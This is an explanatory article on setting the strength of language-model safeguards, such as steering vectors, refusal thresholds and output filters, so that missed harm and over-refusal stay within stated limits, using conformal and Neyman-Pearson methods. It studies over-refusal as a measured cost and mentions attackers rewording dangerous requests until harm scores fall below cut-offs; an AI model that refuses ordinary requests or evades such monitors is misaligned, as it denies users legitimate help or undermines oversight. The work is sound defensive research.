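# Setting the Strength of AI Safety Interventions to Meet Stated Error Limits

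## Adjustable safeguards and the errors they trade

A safeguard on a language model is any mechanism that keeps the model from helping with harmful requests. It may alter the model's internal computation, refuse certain requests, or filter the model's output. Developers can adjust the strength of many safeguards without retraining the model. If a safeguard is too weak, the model will still help with some harmful requests, but if it is too strong, it will interfere with harmless ones.

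Developers often choose the strength by trying several values and keeping one that looks good. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that the choice "remains largely heuristic" for steering, a popular technique. A more disciplined method uses labelled examples to choose a strength that keeps a named error rate below a stated limit, with a statistical guarantee that holds for finite samples. Many of the tools come from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended it from prediction errors to a much wider class of losses.

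### Three safeguards and their settings

One example is a chat assistant that must not help with dangerous requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. Its developer can intervene before the model answers, inside the model, or after it has written a reply. In each case, λ (lambda) is the setting, and a larger λ means a stronger intervention.

Inside the model, text becomes long lists of numbers called activations, which pass from layer to layer. A steering vector v is a direction among those activations that goes with some behaviour, in this case refusal. While the model runs, the developer adds a multiple of v to the activation h:

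h' = h + λv

The multiplier λ is the steering coefficient. Many steering papers write it as α, which statisticians use for an error limit. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a common method to find v. It runs the model on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, averages the activations over each group, and takes the difference. A positive coefficient then induces refusal and a negative one induces compliance. In this basic form, steering applies the same push to every request, harmful or not. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can make a model refuse harmless queries too, a result that *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports measurements in which refusals of harmful and benign prompts both rise with the coefficient.

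A refusal threshold screens requests. A classifier, or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations), gives each request x a harm score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the assistant refuses when s(x) ≥ 1 − λ. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5, so the assistant refuses on weaker evidence of harm.

An output filter applies the same kind of rule to the reply. According to *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), commercial moderation services compute a risk score for the text, and the user sees the text only if the score does not exceed a cut-off. Filtering the reply can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question and allow a harmless answer to an alarming one.

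*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early way to adjust refusal without retraining. Until then, a developer who wanted a different refusal rate would typically retrain the model with a different share of refusals in the data. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on replies that each began with a special token, one for refusals and another for ordinary answers. The assistant refuses whenever the model's probability for the refusal token exceeds a cut-off T, so λ = 1 − T. They tested this on questions that a model should decline, whether for danger or for many other reasons, and on 379 similar but answerable questions. With T = 0.1, the model refused 22.8% of the answerable questions, up from 13.3% with no cut-off, and correctly refused 95% of incomplete questions, up from 90.7%.

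The token did not always determine whether the model refused. A judge model classed 29 of the 1,048 replies that began with the refusal token as answers, and 46 of the 323 that began with the answer token as refusals. A developer who wants to control errors therefore has to count them in the replies users receive.

### Missed harm and false intervention

A missed harm, or false negative, is a harmful request or output that the safeguard lets through. A false intervention, or false positive, occurs when the safeguard acts on something safe, as in over-refusal, where an assistant declines a harmless request. The invented counts below, for 200 harmful and 800 safe requests, show how each setting of a refusal threshold produces both error rates.

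| Setting λ | Cut-off on harm score | Harmful requests answered (of 200) | Missed-harm rate | Safe requests refused (of 800) | False-intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 24 | 12% | 8 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5% | 32 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 4 | 2% | 120 | 15% |

*Invented counts, for illustration only.*

Each row is an operating point, the pair of error rates that a fixed setting produces. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that there is "no free lunch", meaning that any attempt to reduce missed harm must reduce utility or usability. This follows almost automatically for a single scorer with a movable cut-off, since lowering the cut-off can only add refusals, and some of them will usually fall on safe requests. It need not hold when one scorer is replaced with another. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two scores for monitoring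 a model's solutions to mathematical problems. When false alarms were tolerated on about 30% of correct solutions, a trained verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong ones, while the model's own token probabilities caught about half. Choosing λ trades one error rate against the other for a given score, and improving that trade-off requires a better score.

The two rates have different denominators, which matters a great deal when harm is rare. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-intervention rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to human reviewers, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750. The half-point increase, which would look negligible on a balanced test set, adds about 250 reviews a day.

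With a single adjustable setting, a developer can usually limit one error and then make the other as small as that limit allows. The developer must judge which error does more harm and so should be limited. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) keeps the missed-attack rate below a limit and then maximises the share of benign queries that pass. Anthropic's researchers did the reverse in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), capping false interventions on several sets of ordinary queries and then maximising the share of attacks caught within those caps. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds for an early version of a successor system so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original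 system.

### Loss, risk and the calibration set

The loss is the error on one example. For missed harm, it is 1 if the assistant helps with a harmful request and 0 if it does not, though a loss can also be graded, for example by how much dangerous detail a reply contains. The risk R(λ) is the average loss over the whole population of relevant requests. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that the risk is a fixed number once λ is fixed. Nobody can observe that number, because nobody has the whole population. The error limit α (alpha) is the highest risk the developer will accept.

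The developer estimates the risk using a calibration set of labelled examples, which are kept out of training and used only to choose the setting. An example helps estimate an error rate only if that error could occur on it, so in the invented table, all the evidence about missed harm comes from the 200 harmful requests and none from the 800 safe ones.

Error rates on old examples can predict error rates on new ones only under some assumption that connects the two. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose the harmful calibration requests are shuffled together with the next live harmful request. If they are exchangeable, someone reading them can do no better than chance at picking out the live one. The live request is equally likely to be any request in the set, so the error rate on the whole set is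 also the probability of an error on the live request.

Independent draws from one unchanging population satisfy the exchangeability assumption, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that other data can satisfy it too. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) points out that it is not enough for each example to have the same distribution. Suppose that the log lists requests in pairs and that each pair comes from one user. Every request may have the same distribution, but neighbouring requests resemble each other, and shuffling would destroy that pattern. A more familiar failure is change over time. *WATCH* (2025), a work on monitoring deployed models, describes exchangeability intuitively as a data distribution that stays the same over time, which is rarely true of the requests users send to a chat assistant.

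### Why a setting that just meets the limit can fail

Suppose the developer accepts a missed-harm risk of at most α = 5%. The developer might want to deploy λ = 0.5 because, in the invented table, it meets that limit exactly, with 10 misses in 200, and affects safe users much less than λ = 0.7.

But 200 requests are only a sample, and a setting with a true risk of 7% would show ten misses or fewer in about one such sample in six. If the threshold is finely adjustable, a developer who always stops where the observed error reaches the limit will end up with a true error above it in roughly half of all samples. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) addresses the same problem for a threshold that determines which records a cheap model may process in place of an expensive one. It shows that the observed result has to beat the target by a margin, which shrinks as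 labelled examples accumulate. Some earlier methods that left out the margin frequently delivered a precision below 65% when the user had asked for 90%.

Choosing among candidates also adds bias. If twenty versions of a safeguard each had a true risk of 7% and their sampling errors were independent, the chance that at least one would show 5% or less on 200 requests would be about 97%, and a developer looking for a passing version would find it. Candidates tested on the same requests share much of their sampling error, so the real chance is lower, but the bias is in the same direction. Zeighami and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of missing the target when a developer simply takes the most useful candidate that passes its test. The bound grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

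People commonly tune safeguards this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* sweeps over combinations of input and output thresholds and keeps the one that catches the most attacks within the caps. It also checks the system on separate data, a random sample of 5,000 production conversations, where the system raises the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The same mistake is easy to make with steering. *PatchBench* (2026) picks the steering strength on a validation set, aiming for many refusals of harmful prompts and little damage to response quality. This is reasonable tuning, but it doesn't bound either error. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) warns that a single strength can score well while neighbouring strengths do not, and it doesn't treat such isolated peaks as reliable operating points.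 Testing on fresh data at least gives an unbiased estimate of how the chosen setting performs, so *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tunes its coefficients on half of its questions and tests them on the other half.

A safeguard can exceed its error limit for reasons other than chance. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to score emails for phishing and tuned a cut-off on validation data for a false-intervention rate of 1%. On test data the rate was 4.0%. With 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, sampling error would typically move a 1% rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, so it cannot explain the gap. The more likely cause is that the score took only eleven distinct values. Many emails had the same score, and a cut-off on the wrong side of a tied group flags the whole group. A conformal threshold, which handles ties conservatively, reduced the rate to 0.8%, but the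 share of malicious emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

### Average and high-probability guarantees

A guarantee is a statement about all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, so the developer does not have to hope that the one they used was typical. These guarantees come in two strengths.

An average guarantee means that the risk is at most α on average over the possible calibration sets. Conformal risk control, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, gives this kind of guarantee. A particular set can still produce a setting with a risk above α, provided that the average over all sets stays within the limit. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), which applies the idea to filters that veto proposed actions, states that the bound is not "a guarantee for each fixed calibration set".

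A high-probability guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the setting the developer ends up with has a risk of at most α. The failure probability δ (delta) is the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set so unrepresentative that the chosen setting has a risk above α.

Suppose a hundred developers each draw their own calibration set from the same population, with α = 5% and δ = 10%. Under the average guarantee, their true risks should average 5% or less, but forty of them might still have a true risk of 6%. Under the high-probability guarantee, no more than about ten should exceed 5%, though there is no bound on how far those ten exceed it. For conformal prediction with a 10% error limit and 1,000 calibration examples, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that the true error rate is typically between 8% and 12%, depending on the draw.

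Schirmer and colleagues note that the stronger, high-probability guarantee leads to a more cautious threshold and typically needs more calibration data. In their experiments, which limited false alarms, the monitor with the average guarantee caught more of the wrong solutions. The high-probability version still seems the better fit for a developer who calibrates once and runs that setting for months, because the average is taken over many calibration sets and this developer draws only one. Results for someone who recalibrates often, on fresh data and for many products, come closer to that average. Under either guarantee, a 5% limit on missed harm still permits the assistant to help with one in twenty harmful requests.

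### What no guarantee covers

A bound on one type of error does not limit the other. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a threshold on GPT-4o's scores, false interventions fell to 0.1%, well within the guaranteed limit of 1%. But the system caught only 56.4% of the malicious emails, so they judged it unfit to deploy.

The loss also counts only what the labels record. If annotators marked requests about weapons but not requests about fraud, a certified missed-harm risk of 5% applies only to weapons. The way examples come to be labelled can also bias the data. A company can confirm an email as legitimate only if a system cleared it automatically, an analyst reviewed it or a customer vouched for it, and Bista and colleagues warn that each of these routes introduces a selection bias.

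A limit on the average error rate also does not protect any single user or topic. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A method that is always right for A and always wrong for B has a 10% error rate, so it satisfies a 10% limit. Similarly, if one in twenty harmful requests to the chat assistant concerns chemistry, the safeguard could miss all of those, catch all the rest, and still meet a 5% limit on missed harm.

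The calibrated bound assumes that live requests resemble the calibration set. If the assistant launches in a new language, or a new way of phrasing dangerous questions spreads among its users, the bound no longer applies as stated, even if the observed error stays low. Attackers create this mismatch deliberately when they rewrite a dangerous request until its harm score drops below the cut-off, because they are searching for inputs that the calibration set lacks.

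## How error rates respond to steering strength

Raising λ lowers the cut-off on a fixed harm score, which can add refusals but never remove them. So as λ grows, missed harm falls or stays the same, and false intervention rises or stays the same, for any model and any data.

Steering does not guarantee that the error rate moves in one direction as the coefficient λ increases. Each value of λ changes the activations from which the model computes its reply, so the model writes a new reply each time and may answer a request at λ = 3 that it refused at λ = 2. The simplest statistical rules for calibration require the error to move in one direction, so whether they apply to steering depends on how real models behave.

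### What theory predicts

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives the curves for a simplified language model. The model's vocabulary is divided into equal-sized, non-overlapping groups of tokens (words or pieces of words), one for each concept. Every context contains tokens of a single concept, and a token is more likely to follow a context of its own concept than a context of another. The model gives each context its own activation h, and a linear map turns h into a score for every possible next token. After training, the model reproduces the probabilities in its data exactly. The researchers acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed list of words.

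The steering vector v is the usual difference of means, between contexts of the target concept and other contexts. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after the target contexts, minus its average after the others. M is high for tokens typical of the target concept. Under these assumptions, adding λv to the activation multiplies each token's probability by e^(λM(z)), and the total must still be one:

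p_λ(z) = p(z) e^(λM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(λM(z′)), with the sum over all tokens z′

As λ grows, a token gains probability while its M is above the probability-weighted average of M across all tokens. That average rises with λ because probability shifts towards tokens with a high M. It eventually exceeds the M of almost every token, and each token's probability starts to fall once the average passes its M. An invented example with three possible first words shows the effect.

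| λ | "Sure" (M = 0) | "However" (M = 1) | "Sorry" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

*Invented probabilities, rounded, for illustration only.*

"However" peaks at about 32%, near λ = 2.2, and then "Sorry" replaces it. The paper proves that most tokens rise and then fall in this way. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which rise throughout, and those with the lowest M, which fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a smaller coefficient than tokens inside it.

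The combined probability of the target concept's tokens always increases with λ, following an S-shaped curve. If refusal behaved like such a concept, missed harm would keep falling as λ increased. Some other concepts become steadily less likely. However, the probability of a concept that contains none of the extreme tokens approaches zero under very strong steering in either direction, so it must rise over one range of λ and fall over another.

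The third result concerns cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts real text. For small λ, steering increases it by approximately

½ λ² × (the variance of M across next tokens, averaged over contexts)

The cross-entropy has no linear term in λ because a fully trained model sits at the minimum of this loss. A small λ therefore raises the cross-entropy very little, and doubling λ quadruples the increase. This holds only near zero. Transformers rescale their activations to a standard size, so a very large λ leaves the activations pointing along v without making them ever larger. The paper proves that, in the limit of large λ, the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt and the cross-entropy levels off.

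When steering is so strong that the reply no longer depends on the prompt, the model refuses harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, so the missed-harm and false-intervention rates add up to 100%. The safeguard then cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even if it can at moderate strength.

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters, steering towards twelve concepts such as joy, evil, lying and medicine, but not refusal. All the models showed the predicted rise and fall in individual token probabilities and a U-shaped cross-entropy curve around zero steering strength, measured on a million tokens of web text. To measure concept probability, the researchers sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked another model whether the concept was present. They found the predicted S-shape "more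 often true than false", but some curves dipped before they rose again.

The dips have at least two causes. Sometimes punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. In a small Gemma model steered towards evil, the judge created a false early peak by counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil at low strengths. A stricter judging prompt removed much of that peak. A developer who finds a bend in an error curve should therefore check the labels before attributing the bend to the model.

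### What happens to refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* supplies the missing measurements for refusal. The researchers computed eleven refusal vectors, each from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 benign ones. The prompts to decline ranged from hate speech to questions that lacked necessary information or treated the model as a person. The researchers then steered Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on 100 prompts that it should refuse (called "harmful" below) and 100 benign ones. They chose these prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. The table gives the results for two of the vectors, one built from general safety prompts and the other from prompts that treat the model as a person.

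| Coefficient λ | Safety vector: harmful refused | Safety vector: benign refused | "Person" vector: harmful refused | "Person" vector: benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 95% | 24% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 95% | 38% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 66% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The researchers report that both rates rise with strength and that the gap between them is widest at intermediate strengths. For the safety vector, the gap is 70 percentage points at λ = 10 and almost zero at λ = 60. The near-zero gap matches the theoretical limit, in which the model treats every prompt alike. The published figures for Gemma include no values between λ = 0 and λ = 10, so the best coefficient could be somewhat smaller than 10.

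With all eleven vectors, over-refusal fell from 50% at λ = 0 to between 20% and 29% at λ = 10, then rose to between 88% and 100% as λ increased further. The 50% figure is a weak baseline because it results from how the prompts were selected. Some were probably borderline cases that the model would have answered on a second attempt. Still, a developer with a 30% limit who assumed that over-refusal was lowest without steering would test λ = 0, see 50%, and conclude that no coefficient could meet the limit, although λ = 10 does on these prompts.

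The rate of missed harm can also start rising again as steering gets stronger. In a second experiment, the researchers built vectors for Llama from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many components of which only a few are active at once. Several of the measured curves are not monotonic, although the researchers describe the effect of these vectors as monotonic too. With the vector for incomplete requests, the share of harmful prompts refused fell from 97% to 92% and then 77% as the coefficient λ went from 1.0 to 1.1 and 1.2. The drop is far too large to be chance on 100 prompts. Perhaps the text had begun to break down, and the judge did not count garbled replies as refusals. A developer who raised λ from 1.0 to 1.2 for extra safety would have increased the measured rate of missed harm from 3% to 23%.

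All eleven vectors trade refusal against over-refusal in a similar way, even though they point in quite different directions and some pairs are close to perpendicular. They differ more in the wording of the refusals, which may cite ethics, the limits of an AI system or a lack of context. They also differ in how quickly they take effect as the coefficient rises. At λ = 60, the model refused at least 96% of benign prompts with each of the seven safety-related vectors, but between 47% and 71% with the other four. The coefficient needed varies even more between models. Most vectors produced near-total refusal at a coefficient of 100 on Gemma, 15 on Qwen 7B and 2.5 on Llama 3 8B. Coefficients therefore can't be compared directly across models or vectors, and changing either requires a new calibration.

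All these rates depend on WildGuard, a classifier that labeled each reply as a refusal or not. On a set of 450 replies, its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 89.5% of the time, and most of the mismatches were partial refusals on which the annotators also disagreed with each other. This agreement is high enough to show the shape of a curve but not to certify a 5% error limit, because the 10.5% disagreement rate is about twice that limit.

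### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering also changes behaviours unintentionally. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects for 67 behaviours, including concision, empathy and refusal strictness, in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a separate model rated every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings to estimate how steering one behaviour affected another. The measurements took about 128,000 steered replies per model.

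Between a third and a half of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of strengths, and the largest exceeded one point. Random vectors changed the ratings by less than 0.01. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering made replies either fuller or terser in several respects at once.

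Steering towards one trait often affected a second trait differently from how steering towards the second affected the first. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. A common safety check compares the angle between two steering vectors, but that angle is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these differences. The best variant of the check explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and a small overlap with the refusal vector was no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

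Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast the side effects without steering. They used ordinary replies to learn a linear map W, which predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, and a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for steering along v is the inner product of Wv and r. Its sign predicts whether the other behaviour will increase or decrease.

Among the tenth of cases with the largest forecasts, the forecasts got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The plain angle check was right 66% to 75% of the time in its own largest tenth, a difference within the statistical error. The forecasts ranked side effects better than the plain angle did, but their correlation with the measured ranking was only 0.27 to 0.39, whereas an error-free forecast could have reached roughly 0.8 to 0.9.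 How much the affected behaviour tended to move under other vectors was a better guide to the size of an effect, but a developer can learn this only by steering.

Such forecasts can help a developer decide which behaviours to test first. They cannot replace the tests, because about a quarter of the flagged signs were wrong and the method does not estimate sizes in usable units.

In the same experiment, Ong and colleagues tested whether a straight line adequately described the significant effects. They rejected it in 12% to 23% of the prompt-level tests, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Most departures from a straight line were small. However, the researchers had first limited each coefficient to a range in which the text stayed coherent, which excluded the strengths where the largest reversals would be likely. The ranges also ran from negative to positive coefficients, so if steering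 in either direction harmed a behaviour equally, the average slope would be zero and this method would record no side effect.

### Letting the strength depend on the input

In the theoretical model, the coefficient at which a token's probability peaks varies with context. One fixed coefficient may therefore be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others, and several methods compute a separate strength for each prompt.

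Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, push each activation as far as possible without leaving the region where activations normally lie when the model shows the desired behaviour. They first collect activations from prompts on which the model already behaves as desired, and compress them to a few dimensions. They then measure distance from the centre of this group with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as longer in directions where the group varies little. The strength for a new activation h is

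the largest λ such that distance(h + λv) ≤ ε

where ε is the distance within which 95% of the collected activations fall. Squaring the condition turns it into a quadratic inequality in λ, so a formula gives the answer at every token. If no λ brings the activation inside the region, the method uses the one that comes closest. It steers only at layers where v separates the two kinds of prompt well enough.

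On three open-ended writing tasks, this method closed an average of 43% to 64% of the gap to full success, depending on the model, compared with 26% to 41% for a fixed coefficient of 1. The text was slightly less fluent. On one of the tasks, a fixed coefficient of 1.5 achieved less of the intended change than a coefficient of 1 in four of the six models, which is further evidence that stronger steering is not always more effective.

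An adaptive rule can still fail badly. MERA, an earlier method that Vogels and colleagues used for comparison, produced near-gibberish on some of these tasks. They had calibrated its one free parameter on a spam-detection dataset and reused the value everywhere, which may well be why. Their own method has three such parameters: the share of variance kept in the compression, the separation a layer must reach, and ε. They chose the 95% level for ε by analogy with the 5% level of significance tests. This level limits how far an activation may deviate from a set of examples, but we can't infer from it how often the model will miss harm or refuse a safe request.

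Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), a method that Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) present in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead estimates whether a token needs steering at all. At each layer, a logistic classifier learns to separate examples of the unwanted behaviour from neutral ones. Its output g(h), between 0 and 1, decides how to blend the original activation with the steered one. When steering consists of adding λv, the blend reduces to

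h' = h + g(h)λv

so the effective coefficient is g(h)λ. An ordinary token with g near 0 stays almost as it was, while a suspicious one gets nearly the full push. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that this reduces toxic output at a lower cost to general performance than uniform steering does, and that it outperforms three earlier conditional methods, including MERA. The extra computation is tiny compared with that of a transformer layer.

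The developer still has to choose the overall strength λ, the number of dimensions in the classifier's input, and the minimum classifier accuracy for steering at a layer. λ is optional, but omitting it is the same as setting it to 1. The gate does not fully protect harmless requests, because a logistic classifier never outputs exactly zero. With g = 0.02, a λ of 100 still shifts a harmless token's activations by 2v. The classifier is also trained on averages over whole texts that the model processed without steering, but it has to classify single tokens whose activations steering at earlier layers may already have shifted.

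The practical way to calibrate such a method is to fix every part except one number, such as λ or ε, and treat that number as the setting. The calibration set cannot include the examples used to train the gate. The error curve for this setting may be flatter than the one for plain steering, but the error rate won't necessarily move in only one direction as the setting changes.

### Which errors move in one direction

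A developer can rely on an error rate moving in only one direction as λ increases when λ is a cut-off on a fixed score and crossing it triggers a standard refusal or blocks a finished reply. This holds only for errors counted over a fixed group, such as missed harm among all harmful requests. The share of refusals that were mistaken can rise or fall, because the total number of refusals also changes with λ. The refusal token of Jain and colleagues does not quite meet the condition, because their model sometimes wrote the token and then answered anyway.

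Steering can have part of this property if the developer fixes the coefficient and moves only a cut-off that decides which requests to steer. As the cut-off drops, each request switches once, from its unsteered reply to its steered one. Lowering the cut-off therefore cannot increase missed harm, provided that steering never turns a refusal into an answer.

It is reasonable to expect missed harm to fall as the coefficient itself increases at moderate strengths, where the text is still coherent, but the reversals in Llama show that this can't be assumed. There is less reason to expect over-refusal to change steadily, since it first fell and then rose in the one detailed set of measurements. Damage to general text prediction grows at first and then levels off. Steering may also increase or decrease another behaviour as a side effect.

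A smooth average is not enough for basic conformal risk control either, because the method requires the loss on every example to move in only one direction as steering strength increases. The refusal rate can rise steadily even while some requests change from refused to answered, as long as more change from answered to refused.

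## Setting one threshold to meet one error limit

The easiest safeguard to calibrate has a fixed harm score, one cut-off and a limit on one kind of error. Raising the safeguard's strength, λ, then can't increase missed harm. Conformal risk control uses a calibration set to choose a λ that keeps the error within the limit on average, while a rule from Neyman-Pearson classification keeps it within the limit with high probability. Under either rule, the developer counts errors on the calibration set and allows somewhat fewer than the limit would suggest.

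### Conformal risk control

Suppose the limit is on missed harm and the developer has n harmful requests. The loss L_i(λ) on request i lies between 0 and 1 and can only fall as λ rises. The calibration risk R̂(λ) is the average of the n losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the smallest λ for which

(n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

The left side is what the average loss would be after adding one more request on which the safeguard failed completely. When every loss is 0 or 1, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

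In the invented example with 200 harmful requests and a 5% limit, λ = 0.5 produced exactly 10 misses. The rule rejects this setting because (10 + 1)/(200 + 1) is about 5.5%, which is above the limit, but it would accept nine misses. Only λ = 0.7 qualifies among the three settings. It has 4 misses but refuses 15% of safe requests, compared with 4% at λ = 0.5. A developer who can adjust the cut-off in finer steps could choose a setting with nine misses and refuse fewer safe requests. If no setting passes, the method uses the largest λ, which here means refusing every request.

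The proof compares the developer with an imaginary one who also knows the loss on the next harmful request, L_{n+1}(λ). The imaginary developer picks λ*, the smallest setting at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α.

1. The next loss is at most 1, so any setting that passes the real rule also passes the imaginary one. The real choice λ̂ is therefore at least as large as λ*.
2. The loss on the next request can't rise with λ, so L_{n+1}(λ̂) ≤ L_{n+1}(λ*).
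3. λ* depends on which n + 1 losses there are but not on their order. If the requests are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of them. The expected value of L_{n+1}(λ*) is then the average of all n + 1 losses at λ*, which is at most α.

The expected loss on the next request, at the setting the developer actually chose, is therefore at most α. Step 2 relies on the loss moving in only one direction as the setting increases, so it fails for a steering coefficient whose effect can reverse. Step 3 relies on exchangeability. The theorem also requires that the largest setting bring every loss down to α or less, and that each loss be continuous from the right so that a smallest passing setting exists. A refusal threshold that can refuse everything meets both conditions.

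The proof holds even if the score is inaccurate. If the score is useless, the rule still keeps missed harm within the limit by refusing nearly everyone.

The rule keeps the average risk close to the limit. For independent examples whose losses have no fixed jump points, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average risk is at least α − 2/(n+1). They also tested the rule on a graded loss, the share of a tumour's pixels that an image model misses. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit, the risk averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, partly because each risk was measured on only 781 test images. Many individual splits therefore exceeded 10%, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the average.

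### The same rule for false interventions

For a limit on false interventions, the calibration set consists of n safe requests, and the loss is 1 if the assistant refuses. This loss rises with λ, so the developer takes the largest λ that satisfies the same inequality. The same proof works with the order of the settings reversed. Someone who knew the next loss would choose a λ at least as large as λ̂, and the loss can't be higher at the smaller λ̂. Schirmer and colleagues use this form for their monitor and define its false-alarm risk on safe outputs only.

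The developer sorts the safe calibration requests by harm score and, if the rule allows k refusals, sets the threshold just above the (k+1)-th highest score. When several requests tie at that score, none of them is refused, so a score with few possible values can leave much of the allowance unused. That probably explains why the threshold that Bista and colleagues calibrated on GPT-4o's phishing score caught only 56.4% of malicious emails. When they averaged the score over three runs, which gives it more possible values, the share caught rose to 73.2%, and the threshold still flagged only 0.5% of legitimate emails.

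### A rule for the threshold the developer actually deploys

Neyman-Pearson classification keeps one error rate below a limit while minimizing the other. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulates the common practice of setting the threshold where the observed error reaches the limit. Of 1,000 thresholds set this way for a 5% limit, each on its own data set, only about half had a true error below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

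Their remedy is to fix the number of errors in advance, using a calculation that is exact when the scores have no ties. Suppose the limit α is on false interventions and the cut-off will sit at the (k+1)-th highest of n benign calibration scores, so that k prompts lie above it. Let c be the unknown cut-off that a share α of all benign prompts would exceed. The true false-intervention rate is above α only if the chosen cut-off lies below c, and that happens only if at most k calibration prompts score above c. Each of them does so with probability α, independently of the others. The chance of exceeding the limit is therefore

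P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k)

The developer uses the largest k for which this probability is at most δ. Ties can only lower the probability if the safeguard flags only scores strictly above the cut-off. The calculation requires the examples to be independent, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

The developer is in effect choosing among a thousand possible thresholds but needs no correction for trying so many. Lowering the threshold only adds flagged prompts, so every threshold that breaks the limit lies on the same side of c. The rule can choose one of these only if the sample contains too few scores above c, and the formula gives the probability of that one event.

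*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) derives an equivalent test for losses of 0 or 1. For each setting, the test computes an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true error rate R at which seeing as few errors as were observed would still have a probability of at least δ. The developer accepts settings whose bound is at most α. Graded losses require a more general bound, which uses up some of the error allowance. Schirmer and colleagues used such a bound, Hoeffding-Bentkus, even though their loss is 0 or 1. The exact binomial bound would have made their high-probability monitor slightly less cautious.

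### A 1% limit with 1,000 benign prompts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 benign prompts and wants the assistant to refuse at most 1% of benign requests. If k is the number of flagged prompts, conformal risk control requires (k + 1)/1,001 ≤ 1%, so it allows up to 9. The Neyman-Pearson rule with δ = 5% allows up to 4. The table compares both rules with setting the threshold so that 1% of the prompts are flagged.

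| Rule | Prompts it may flag, of 1,000 | True rate, averaged over calibration sets | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate of at most 1% | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Neyman-Pearson, δ = 10% | 5 | 0.60% | 6.6% |
| Neyman-Pearson, δ = 5% | 4 | 0.50% | 2.9% |

*Calculated for independent prompts without tied scores.*

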